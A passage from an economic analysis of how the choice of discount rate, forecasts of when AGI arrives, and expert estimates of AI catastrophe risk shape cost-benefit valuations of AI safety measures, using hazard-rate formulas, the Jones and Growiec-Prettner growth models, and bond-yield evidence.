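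When the researchers repeated the survey in 2023, the date moved to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such answers depend heavily on the question's wording and that the experts have no track record on this subject. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, but the even-odds date was 2116. At a 7 percent discount rate, a benefit in 2047 is worth more than 100 times as much as the same benefit in 2116.

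*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the spring 2026 results of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100. To count as AGI, a system must outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

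The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100. Including it moves the even-odds date to about 2057, close to the 2022 survey's 2059. The panel and the survey covered different people and different milestones, but not all expert forecasts have moved sharply earlier.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) list expected AI arrival dates in *The Economics of p(doom)*, including the median on the forecasting website Metaculus, which was 2032 as of April. That month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

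In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by forecasting that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

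| Forecast | Year | Discount factor at 2 percent | Discount factor at 7 percent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that replaces AI researchers (November 2026) | 2027 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Metaculus median (April 2026) | 2032 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023) | 2047 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| LEAP experts, if AGI arrives by 2100 (2026) | 2050 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 3.2 |
| Survey of AI researchers (2022) | 2059 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 4.9 |

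The factors in the table run from the end of 2026.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR measured the automation of AI research, which is weak evidence of how quickly AI would then surpass experts in every other field. Progress in those fields may depend on data that takes time to collect. This is a serious gap in the argument for the 2027 forecast, but a weaker reason to return to a forecast of 2050. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it, the superforecasters' most of all. As a small example, the median expert in LEAP's spring survey predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a model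 before the survey closed.

A date somewhat earlier than 2050 therefore seems reasonable for AGI. If the date is in the 2030s, discounting at 2 percent instead of 7 percent raises the present value by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.9.

### From arrival to catastrophe

Powerful AI could arrive without causing a catastrophe, or cause one only years later. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the date when developers build a system from the dates when it affects the physical world, when people can no longer change the outcome, when AI is visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead.

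Two of these dates matter for a cost-benefit analysis. An agency should discount deaths from the year they happen, but a measure has to work before people lose the ability to change the outcome. If AI takes control in 2030 and people die in 2040, the agency should discount the deaths over fourteen years, although it has only four years to prevent them. The ten years between the two dates reduce the present value of preventing the deaths by 18 percent at a 2 percent discount rate and by 49 percent at 7 percent.

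Analysts also have to separate the probability of a catastrophe from the probability that AGI arrives. Shulman and Thornley explain that Ord's estimate of a 10 percent existential risk from AI over the next century combines a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe if it arrives. Someone who accepts the second number but is certain that AGI will arrive by 2120 would put the risk at 20 percent.

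Evidence that AGI will arrive sooner raises both the discount factor and the probability of a catastrophe in the next decade or two. Suppose someone raises their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 10 to 50 percent and still accepts Ord's 20 percent chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Their estimate of the risk from AGI that arrives by 2036 then rises from 2 to 10 percent. Switching between the federal discount rates has a much smaller effect over ten years.

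### A danger that could come in any year

A danger that could come next year or in sixty years is better described by a hazard rate than by a single date. The hazard rate is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate h is constant, the average wait is 1/h years, so a rate of 10 percent a year means an average wait of ten years, and 2 percent means fifty.

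The chance of getting through t years without a catastrophe is e^(−ht). With continuous compounding at a discount rate r, a loss at time t keeps a share e^(−rt) of its value. The expected discount factor comes from multiplying these two terms by h and adding up the results over all future times:

∫ h × e^(−ht) × e^(−rt) dt = h/(h+r)

At a 7 percent discount rate and a hazard rate of 10 percent, for instance, this is 0.10/0.17, or 0.59. The last two columns compare the effect of the discount rate when the date is uncertain with its effect when the date is fixed:

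| Average wait | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent | 2 compared with 7 percent, uncertain date | 2 compared with 7 percent, fixed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 20 years | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 30 years | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 1.9 times | 4.2 times |
| 50 years | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 2.3 times | 11 times |
| 100 years | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 2.7 times | 120 times |

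The discount rate matters much less when the date of the catastrophe is uncertain, because the catastrophe could happen long before the average date. With an average wait of fifty years, it has an 18 percent chance of happening in the first ten. Those ten years account for 59 percent of the present value of prevention at a 7 percent discount rate. The present value at 2 percent is never more than 3.5 times the value at 7 percent, however low the hazard rate is.

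The formula assumes that the loss is the same whenever it happens and that the catastrophe will eventually happen. If it may never happen, the discounted probability is the formula's result times the probability that it ever does. For a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe, with an average wait of ten years if it comes, the discounted probability is 4.2 percent at a 2 percent rate and 2.9 percent at 7 percent. The formula uses continuous compounding, but the yearly compounding that agencies use would only raise the factor at 7 percent from 0.59 to 0.60.

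The formula also gives the value of removing the danger completely. If a measure only halves a constant hazard rate, a higher discount rate can increase its value. Halving a hazard rate of 10 percent a year is worth 12 percent of the loss at a 2 percent discount rate, but 17 percent at 7 percent. In this model the catastrophe still happens eventually, so the measure only postpones it, here by an average of ten years, and postponing a loss is worth more when the discount rate is higher. When the hazard is low, a higher discount rate reduces the measure's value, as it usually does. Halving a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year is worth about three times as much at 2 percent as at 7 percent.

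A constant hazard rate describes AI risk poorly. The danger may grow as AI becomes more capable, then fall if people learn to control it. Shulman and Thornley assume a constant risk per decade but acknowledge that the most dangerous period may be more than ten years away. They think better preparation in later decades would at least partly offset the greater danger.

LEAP's next survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives a rough schedule for the risk. Experts answered questions about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. They considered two scenarios for 2030, one in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

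The last three columns of the next table are a new calculation from the medians. It spreads the risk evenly within each period, multiplies each year's share by its discount factor, and adds up the results:

| AI progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 | Discounted at 2 percent | Discounted at 3 percent | Discounted at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
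| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 2.8% |

Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 2 percent roughly doubles the discounted risk, while assuming rapid rather than slow AI progress multiplies it by more than five at any of the three rates. The exact figures deserve little weight because the medians for different years may come from different people. Still, the discount rate clearly matters less here than how fast AI improves.

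### Disagreement about the probability

People who answer the same question about AI risk often disagree by far more than a factor of two. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance that it would cause human extinction. The AI experts' medians were 12 and 3 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is worse than the tournament's catastrophe but may fall short of extinction. The tournament's answers therefore suggest that the probability of such an event is between 0.38 and 2.1 percent for superforecasters and between 3 and 12 percent for AI experts.

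The median researcher in the 2022 survey gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the existential risk from AI before 2070 at more than 10 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an estimate of about 10 percent from 241 language models given the survey's question. This probably isn't independent evidence, because the models learned from text that includes the human estimates.

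Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, September 2026) reported one such estimate. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reported that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Klainerman also reported that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 percent but no time limit, which is too little information to calculate a present value.

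Even without the highest figures, these probabilities range from less than half a percent to more than 10 percent. Some include futures in which people lose power but stay alive, which a calculation based on the VSL would leave out.

Estimates of how much a measure would reduce the risk may differ even more. Shulman and Thornley give both 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points for their $400 billion package. One expert might expect a single measure, such as a rule requiring tests before release, to remove a tenth of the risk, and another might expect it to remove a thousandth. Such a rule could even raise the risk if it slowed only the most careful developers.

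These disagreements multiply. Consider two analysts who both think the danger lies ten years away:

- One thinks the risk is 0.4 percent and that a set of measures would remove a hundredth of it. The risk falls by 0.004 percentage points, which is worth $26 billion at a 7 percent discount rate and $42 billion at 2 percent.
- The other thinks the risk is 10 percent and that the same measures would remove a tenth of it. The risk falls by 1 percentage point, which is worth $6.5 trillion at 7 percent and $10.4 trillion at 2 percent.

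Their estimates differ by a factor of 250, while the discount rate changes each estimate by a factor of 1.6.

Under the risk neutrality that OMB generally assumed in 2003, an agency that cannot tell which analyst is right should average their reductions, weighted by probability, rather than pick a figure halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. If the second analyst has only a 10 percent chance of being right, the expected reduction is still about 0.1 percentage points, the same as Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure. Similarly, in Growiec and Prettner's economic model of human welfare, even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on AI safety.

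### Growth in the value of a statistical life

The calculations so far use the same VSL in every year, although people pay more for safety as they get richer. Shulman and Thornley note that the Environmental Protection Agency already updates its VSL to account for growth in real incomes.

If the VSL grows at a rate g, the value today of preventing a death in t years is today's VSL multiplied by:

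((1+g)/(1+r))^t

If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and the VSL rises in proportion, these shares of today's VSL remain:

| Delay | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 30 years | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 50 years | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

At a 7 percent discount rate, the shares at a constant VSL are 0.51, 0.13 and 0.03. Growth in the VSL raises the present value of preventing a global catastrophe at the end of a decade from $646 billion to about $790 billion. Shulman and Thornley leave this growth out, which is another reason their calculation is cautious. If the VSL grew only half as fast as incomes, the ten-year share would be 0.56 instead of 0.62.

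Growth in the VSL makes a measure more likely to pass at every rate, but it doesn't make the choice of rate less important. If the date of the catastrophe is fixed, growth multiplies the results at 2 and 7 percent by the same amount, so for a catastrophe ten years away the result at 2 percent is still 1.6 times the result at 7 percent. If the date is uncertain, growth makes the rate more important, because it gives more weight to late catastrophes. It raises the ratio between the two results from 2.3 to 3.5 when the average wait is fifty years, but only from 1.4 to 1.5 when the average wait is ten years.

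An agency that assumes extremely fast growth in the VSL should also reconsider the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner think output could grow by 20 to 30 percent a year once AI can do all economically valuable work. People would then be rich enough to pay far more for safety. But in the Ramsey formula, faster growth also raises the discount rate. Combining a VSL based on such rapid growth with a 2 percent discount rate would greatly overstate the benefit.

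### When the discount rate changes the decision

The discount rate changes a decision only if the cost of a measure lies between its benefit at 2 percent and its benefit at 7 percent. How often this happens depends on how much is known about the measure.

Suppose an agency knows only that a preventive measure's benefit-cost ratio at a 7 percent discount rate is between 0.03 and 30, and considers every tenfold range within those limits equally likely. If the catastrophe is ten years away, there is a 7 percent chance that the measure fails a benefit-cost test at a 7 percent discount rate but passes at a 2 percent rate. The chance is 21 percent if the catastrophe is thirty years away and 35 percent if it is fifty years away.

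Better evidence about AI risk would raise these chances and make the discount rate more important in the cases that remain close. If the agency could narrow the ratio to between 0.5 and 2, the rate would decide about a third of cases even for a catastrophe ten years away.

The discount rate matters considerably if the danger comes late in the century. In LEAP's survey, half of the experts' risk for the century comes after 2050. Suppose research or new institutions would lower the risk only in those later years. If the risk is spread evenly from 2051 to 2100, the benefit keeps an average of 39 percent of its value at a 2 percent discount rate but less than 6 percent at 7 percent. This sevenfold difference is about as large as many disagreements about the probability of catastrophe, and the lower rates after 2079 in the 2023 schedule would widen it slightly.

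The reply is weaker when the risk is spread over the whole century. If the catastrophe is equally likely in each of the next hundred years, the average discount factor is 0.43 at 2 percent and 0.14 at 7 percent, a threefold difference. At 7 percent, three quarters of the present value of prevention comes from the first twenty years. The early benefits of a measure that works throughout the century may therefore exceed its full cost, even if most of the danger comes later.

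### Acting now or later

Those who expect the danger late can also question why the government should pay now. Waiting ten years cuts the present value of the cost by about half at a 7 percent discount rate, but by only 18 percent at 2 percent. The government might also know more about AI by then, but it might wait too long.

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and works only if it is in place before AGI arrives. For simplicity, suppose also that its expected benefit has a present value of $200 million at either discount rate, and that discounting does not increase the share of this value that comes from scenarios where AGI arrives early. Buying the safeguard now then yields an expected net benefit of $100 million.

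The alternative is to wait until 2039. On the LEAP experts' forecast, there is a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives before then, which is a quarter of the total chance of 80 percent. Waiting therefore loses a quarter of the benefit and leaves $150 million. The government also avoids the cost if AGI has already arrived, so the expected cost is 80 percent of $100 million, discounted over thirteen years:

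| Discount rate | Expected cost if the government waits | Net benefit of waiting | Net benefit of buying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $62 million | $88 million | $100 million |
| 7 percent | $33 million | $117 million | $100 million |

The safeguard passes the cost-benefit test at both discount rates, but the government should buy it now if the rate is 2 percent and wait if it is 7 percent. With discounting, more of the benefit would actually come from preventing early catastrophes, so the table makes waiting look somewhat better than it is.

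Shorter forecasts remove the conflict. If AGI has more than an even chance of arriving before 2039, given that it arrives at all, waiting loses more than half of the $200 million benefit. That leaves less than $100 million even before subtracting the cost, so buying now is better at any positive discount rate. Lifland and colleagues' forecast easily meets this condition, since they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

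## Counting losses that continue after the catastrophe

An analyst who uses the VSL counts the whole loss from a death on the day it happens, so the choice of discount rate matters little for a catastrophe ten years away. But some losses would continue long after the event. Survivors and their descendants might be poorer for generations, and the victims' future children and grandchildren would never be born. If the analyst also counts these losses, which could last for centuries, the discount rate matters a lot even if the catastrophe is close.

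### The value of a stream of losses

If a catastrophe costs the same amount L every year forever, the loss is worth L/r at the time of the event, where r is the discount rate. If the yearly loss grows at a rate g, because the economy would otherwise have grown, the loss is worth L/(r−g). If survivors recover and the loss shrinks by a share k each year, it is worth L/(r+k). The table expresses the results as multiples of the first year's loss:

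| Yearly loss | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent | 2 compared with 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50 | 33 | 14 | 3.5 times |
| Grows by 1 percent a year | 100 | 50 | 17 | 6 times |
| Shrinks by 5 percent a year | 14 | 12.5 | 8 | 1.7 times |

If the catastrophe is ten years away, the ratios in the last column are multiplied by another 1.6. The ratio is then 5.6 for a constant loss and 9.7 for a growing one, but only 2.8 if survivors recover at 5 percent a year, halving the gap in about 14 years. The ratio therefore depends more on whether the damage is permanent than on whether the catastrophe comes in one year or ten.

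If the annual loss grows at the discount rate, the sum of discounted losses is infinite. This happens at a 2 percent discount rate if the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year, so the analyst needs some other reason to give distant losses less weight.

The formulas also require a yearly amount, and lost consumption is a poor choice. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023. At a 2 percent discount rate, the present value of that amount every year forever is $2.8 million. This is well below even the low VSL of $7 million, because people value being alive far more than the things they buy. Adding the two figures would also be wrong, because the VSL already covers the rest of the victim's life.

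A better extension keeps the VSL for the victims and adds only the people who would have come after them. Suppose that a typical victim would have lived another 40 years, and that someone else would then have taken that person's place in the population, and so on forever. The analyst spreads the $7 million over the 40 years, in equal yearly amounts that discount back to $7 million, and then continues the same amounts indefinitely. For the measures described earlier, which lower the probability of a global catastrophe at the end of a decade by 0.1 percentage points, this gives:

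| Losses counted | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent | 2 compared with 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | $1.04 trillion | $945 billion | $646 billion | 1.6 times |
| Deaths and later generations | $1.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $692 billion | 2.8 times |
| The same, if the value of a year of life grows by 1 percent a year | $3.2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $717 billion | 4.5 times |

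Counting losses to later generations, after the fortieth year, adds only 7 to 11 percent to the benefit at a 7 percent discount rate, but can triple it at 2 percent. A $1.5 trillion set of measures fails the cost-benefit test in every row at 7 percent, but passes at 2 percent once the analyst counts later generations.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave these people out, and about 80 percent of the American life-years in their calculation belong to people already alive. Philosophers also disagree about whether never being born is a loss. For readers who think it isn't, the first row applies, and the discount rate matters least there.

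### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists who model AI risk usually add up human welfare over the whole future. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk is worth accepting in return for faster growth.

In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. All the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume a constant amount forever. The discount rate cancels out because a lower rate raises the value of the extra consumption and the value of the future that people might lose in the same proportion.

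What matters is how much people value a year of life. Jones puts it at about $250,000 in the United States, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Society should keep using AI until this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. How long that takes depends on the elasticity of marginal utility:

- At an elasticity of 1, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three.
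- At an elasticity of 2, society should stop after four and a half years. Consumption rises by 57 percent, and the total risk is 4 percent.

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, growth divided by risk is 5. That is below the threshold of 6, so society should not use AI at all.

The two elasticities give different results because, above an elasticity of 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can raise a person's welfare. Jones found that even infinite consumption would then justify only a modest risk.

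In his second model, the economy grows over time, by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, and the risk of extinction comes only at the start. At an elasticity of 2, AI is worth using if that risk is below 4.9 percent. If AI made consumption infinite immediately, the limit would be 7.1 percent.

The discount rate does matter when losses continue after the catastrophe. Jones combines time preference with birth and death rates into a single effective rate, which is 2 percent in his main case. Lowering it to 0.55 percent cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. A lower rate gives more weight to the distant future, and this adds more to the losses from extinction, which are permanent, than to the gains from AI, which mostly brings people close to the ceiling sooner than ordinary growth would.

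The result reverses if AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. The acceptable risk is then 30 percent in the main case and 91 percent with less discounting. In the low-discounting case, the lower death rate cuts the effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 percent. Ignoring changes in consumption, the future is then worth 2,000 years of current welfare with AI, compared with 182 years without it. A 91 percent risk leaves a 9 percent chance of the 2,000 years, which is about as good as a certain 182.

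Much of this comes from population growth, because Jones holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. In another of his examples, the number of births each year is fixed, lifespans double and nobody discounts the future. The acceptable risk is 50 percent. That is still very high, but it shows how much the 91 percent figure depends on counting additional people.

### The 0.28 percent threshold

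Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and reach a much stricter answer. They compare a future in which consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over and consumption grows by 30 percent a year. With a 3 percent discount rate and an elasticity of 1.5, they find AI worth developing only if the one-off risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. The median AI researcher in the 2022 survey put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5 percent, which is well above that threshold, so this result implies that nobody should build such a system.

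The next table gives their thresholds at other discount rates. The last column is a new calculation that puts Jones's value of a year of life into the same model:

| Discount rate on welfare | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 | Elasticity 1.5, Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent | 88% | 0.08% | 4% |
| 1 percent | 69% | 0.22% | 12% |
| 3 percent | 45% | 0.28% | 16% |
| 5 percent | 34% | 0.28% | 16% |

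Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept a higher risk. This holds in their results when the elasticity is 1, but when it is 1.5, the threshold falls as the discount rate falls, for the same reason as in Jones's model.

Varying the discount rate between 1 and 5 percent changes the threshold far less than varying the value of life does. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum, which would put the minimum for an average American at roughly a dollar a year. At an elasticity of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with 6 times in Jones's model. Using Jones's figure raises the threshold from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent, which is above most published estimates of the risk. The 0.28 percent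 figure is therefore weak evidence against developing AI. Neither threshold shows that society should develop it now, though, because both models leave out the option of waiting, which might make AI safer.

The discount rate matters much more in Growiec and Prettner's model if extinction comes later. They also ask how long humanity would have to survive for AI to be worthwhile if AI were certain to eventually cause extinction. With the same elasticity and growth rate, the answer is 118 years at a 5 percent discount rate, 196 years at 3 percent and 613 years at 1 percent.

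In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) found that the value of the distant future can also determine whether faster science is desirable, because faster science might help people engineer deadly viruses. Using experts' forecasts of the danger, he calculated in one version of his model that faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. If welfare stays constant, the future is worth that much only at discount rates below 1 percent. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction about 140 times lower than the experts did, and under their forecasts the future would have to be worth vastly more for faster science to do more harm than good.

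### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks what society should pay to make it safer. In his main case, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of a decade, and spending can eliminate at most half of it. He values a life at $10 million, gives later generations no weight, and assumes people discount welfare by about 1 percent a year. On these assumptions, he calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for the decade.

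Jones doesn't vary the discount rate, but solving his equation with other rates gives 14.8 percent of GDP at a 2 percent rate and 9.6 percent at a 7 percent rate. The difference is small because Jones, like an agency using the VSL, places the whole loss at the date of extinction. When he adds one later generation, the result rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. But he adds that generation as a lump sum at the same date, so the discount rate still matters little. A model that spread later generations over centuries would be far more sensitive to the rate.

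A bigger problem with the size of these figures is that Jones appears to have measured the value of life in years of consumption but the cost of safety in ten-year periods. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. If the value of life and the cost of safety were both measured in years, the first dollar spent on safety would return about 42 cents in his main case, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

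Jones's simpler argument still holds. At $10 million a life, eliminating a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. A measure that removes a tenth of that risk is worth up to $10,000 per person, or about $3.3 trillion in total, before discounting. His main argument fails because he assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that much smaller sums would have a measurable effect.

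### Discounting welfare and discounting dollars

The 3 percent in Growiec and Prettner's model differs from OMB's 3 percent because OMB's rates apply to dollars of consumption, while the rates in these models apply to welfare. The Ramsey formula converts a welfare rate into a rate on dollars if the welfare rate is used in place of pure time preference. With an elasticity of 1.5 and growth of 1.75 percent, a welfare rate of 3 percent corresponds to a rate of about 5.6 percent on dollars.

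The formula also shows what rapid growth would do. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give an example with a pure time preference of 1 percent and an elasticity of 1. If consumption per person grows by 1 percent a year, the discount rate is 2 percent. If AI raises growth to 30 percent, the rate is 31 percent. The table adds other growth rates and OMB's elasticity of 1.4:

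| Growth per person | Discount rate, elasticity 1 | Discount rate, elasticity 1.4 | Value of all future consumption, elasticity 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 2.4 percent | 71 years' worth |
| 2 percent | 3 percent | 3.8 percent | 56 years' worth |
| 10 percent | 11 percent | 15 percent | 20 years' worth |
| 30 percent | 31 percent | 43 percent | 8 years' worth |

A growth boom would greatly reduce the present value of benefits within a decade. Suppose AI starts to accelerate growth in the middle of the decade, so the discount rate is 2 percent for five years and then 31 percent for five years. A $1 million benefit at the end of the decade is then worth about $235,000 today, compared with $820,000 at a steady 2 percent.

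The last column of the table applies the formula for a growing loss, 1/(r−g), using the discount rate from the Ramsey formula. Faster growth makes each future dollar less valuable, but it also increases the number of dollars a catastrophe would destroy. At an elasticity of 1 these effects cancel, and all future consumption is worth 100 years of consumption at today's level, whatever the growth rate. At 1.4 the first effect is stronger, so faster growth lowers the value of future consumption.

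Richer people will pay more to stay alive, so growth raises the dollar value of a life. In Jones's models with an elasticity above 1, the dollar value of a year of life eventually rises about as fast as the value of an extra dollar falls. The two effects then roughly cancel, leaving only the welfare rate. If the VSL rises only in proportion to income, growth still raises the discount rate on lives, but by less than it raises the rate on dollars. With 30 percent growth, an elasticity of 1.4 and a time preference of 1 percent, the effective rate would be 13 percent for lives and 43 percent for dollars. A coming boom is therefore a much stronger reason to discount distant dollars than distant lives.

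### What interest rates suggest about AI

OMB's 2 and 3 percent rates come from the yields on government debt, so they depend partly on what investors expect. Chow and colleagues argue that real interest rates would rise if investors expected advanced AI soon, whether they thought it would make them much richer or kill them. In both cases they would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

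Chow and colleagues tested the part of this argument that concerns growth, but there is no comparable test for the part that concerns extinction. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated real rates by subtracting past inflation from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, along with surveys of expected inflation and growth covering 89 countries. They found that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, and that high real rates tend to come before faster growth.

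In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on debt lasting 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either advanced AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

A low rate is weaker evidence than this suggests. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of goods could keep extra money valuable however rich people become, so people would still want to save. Greater uncertainty can also lower interest rates, because people save more when they might end up poor. None of these exceptions applies to extinction, which leaves nobody to spend the savings. But investors who feared a catastrophe with survivors might buy more government bonds, because a safe payment would be especially valuable afterwards,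 and that would push yields down.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025) gives a reason for rates to rise even further. If wealthier households will control more of the AI systems that replace workers, people will compete to save before those systems arrive. In the paper's model, lenders then demand one-year interest rates of 10 to 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the competition.

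So far, US government bond yields have fallen rather than risen around major AI releases. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) examined 30 releases from November 2022 to December 2025. It found that yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were significant only around the 17 releases when Metaculus forecasters moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

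In a simple version of the standard model, the average release would mean that investors lowered either their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly probability they assign to an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for investors to react this way to faster progress, and Andrews and Farboodi describe other explanations. AI may enrich people who save a lot and want safe assets. It may also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, an explanation they attribute to Kung and colleagues. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron also question whether falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth.

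The type of release may also matter. Andrews and Farboodi report that a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. With this many possible explanations, bond yields are a poor guide to when AI will arrive or how dangerous it is.

If AI news lowers Treasury yields for long enough, the method OMB used in 2003 and 2023 will produce a lower discount rate, and the calculated value of preventing a catastrophe will rise. If investors instead came to fear extinction, yields would rise, and a lasting increase would lead agencies to place less value on preventing it. In the standard model, a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. If the fear lasted long enough to raise OMB's rate from 2 to 3 percent, the value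 of preventing a constant, permanent loss would fall from 50 times the annual loss to 33 times.

### Extinction risk inside the discount rate

Some governments and economists deliberately include the risk of catastrophe in the discount rate. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern set pure time preference at 0.1 percent a year to allow for the chance of human extinction. That rate implies an extinction risk of almost 10 percent over a century. The British Treasury allows one percentage point for catastrophic risk in the Green Book, its guide to evaluating public spending. Its allowance is larger because it includes events that most people would survive.

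If there is a constant yearly chance m that nobody will be around to enjoy a benefit, the expected benefit shrinks by that proportion each year, so adding m to the discount rate is mathematically sound. Growiec and Prettner make this adjustment for dangers other than AI, but only if the decision about AI doesn't change those dangers. A measure meant to prevent an AI catastrophe does change the danger from AI, so that danger must be left out of the rate.

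Adding the catastrophe's hazard rate to the discount rate would count the same danger twice, because the formula for the expected discount factor, h/(h+r), already allows for the chance that the catastrophe happens early. With a hazard rate (h) of 10 percent and a discount rate (r) of 7 percent, the expected discount factor is 0.59. Adding the 10 percent hazard to the discount rate would reduce it to 0.10/0.27, or 0.37, which would undervalue prevention by more than a third.

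The same mistake affects the value of the future that a measure saves. Suppose AI poses a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, all other dangers together pose 0.1 percent, and pure time preference is 1 percent. If welfare is constant as long as humanity survives, the future is worth:

- 1/(0.01 + 0.001 + 0.01), or about 48 years of current welfare, with the danger from AI
- 1/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91 years, without it

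Removing the danger is therefore worth about 43 years of current welfare. An analyst who left the AI risk in the discount rate would value the rescued future as if AI still threatened it, at 48 years instead of 91, and would put the benefit at about 23 years.

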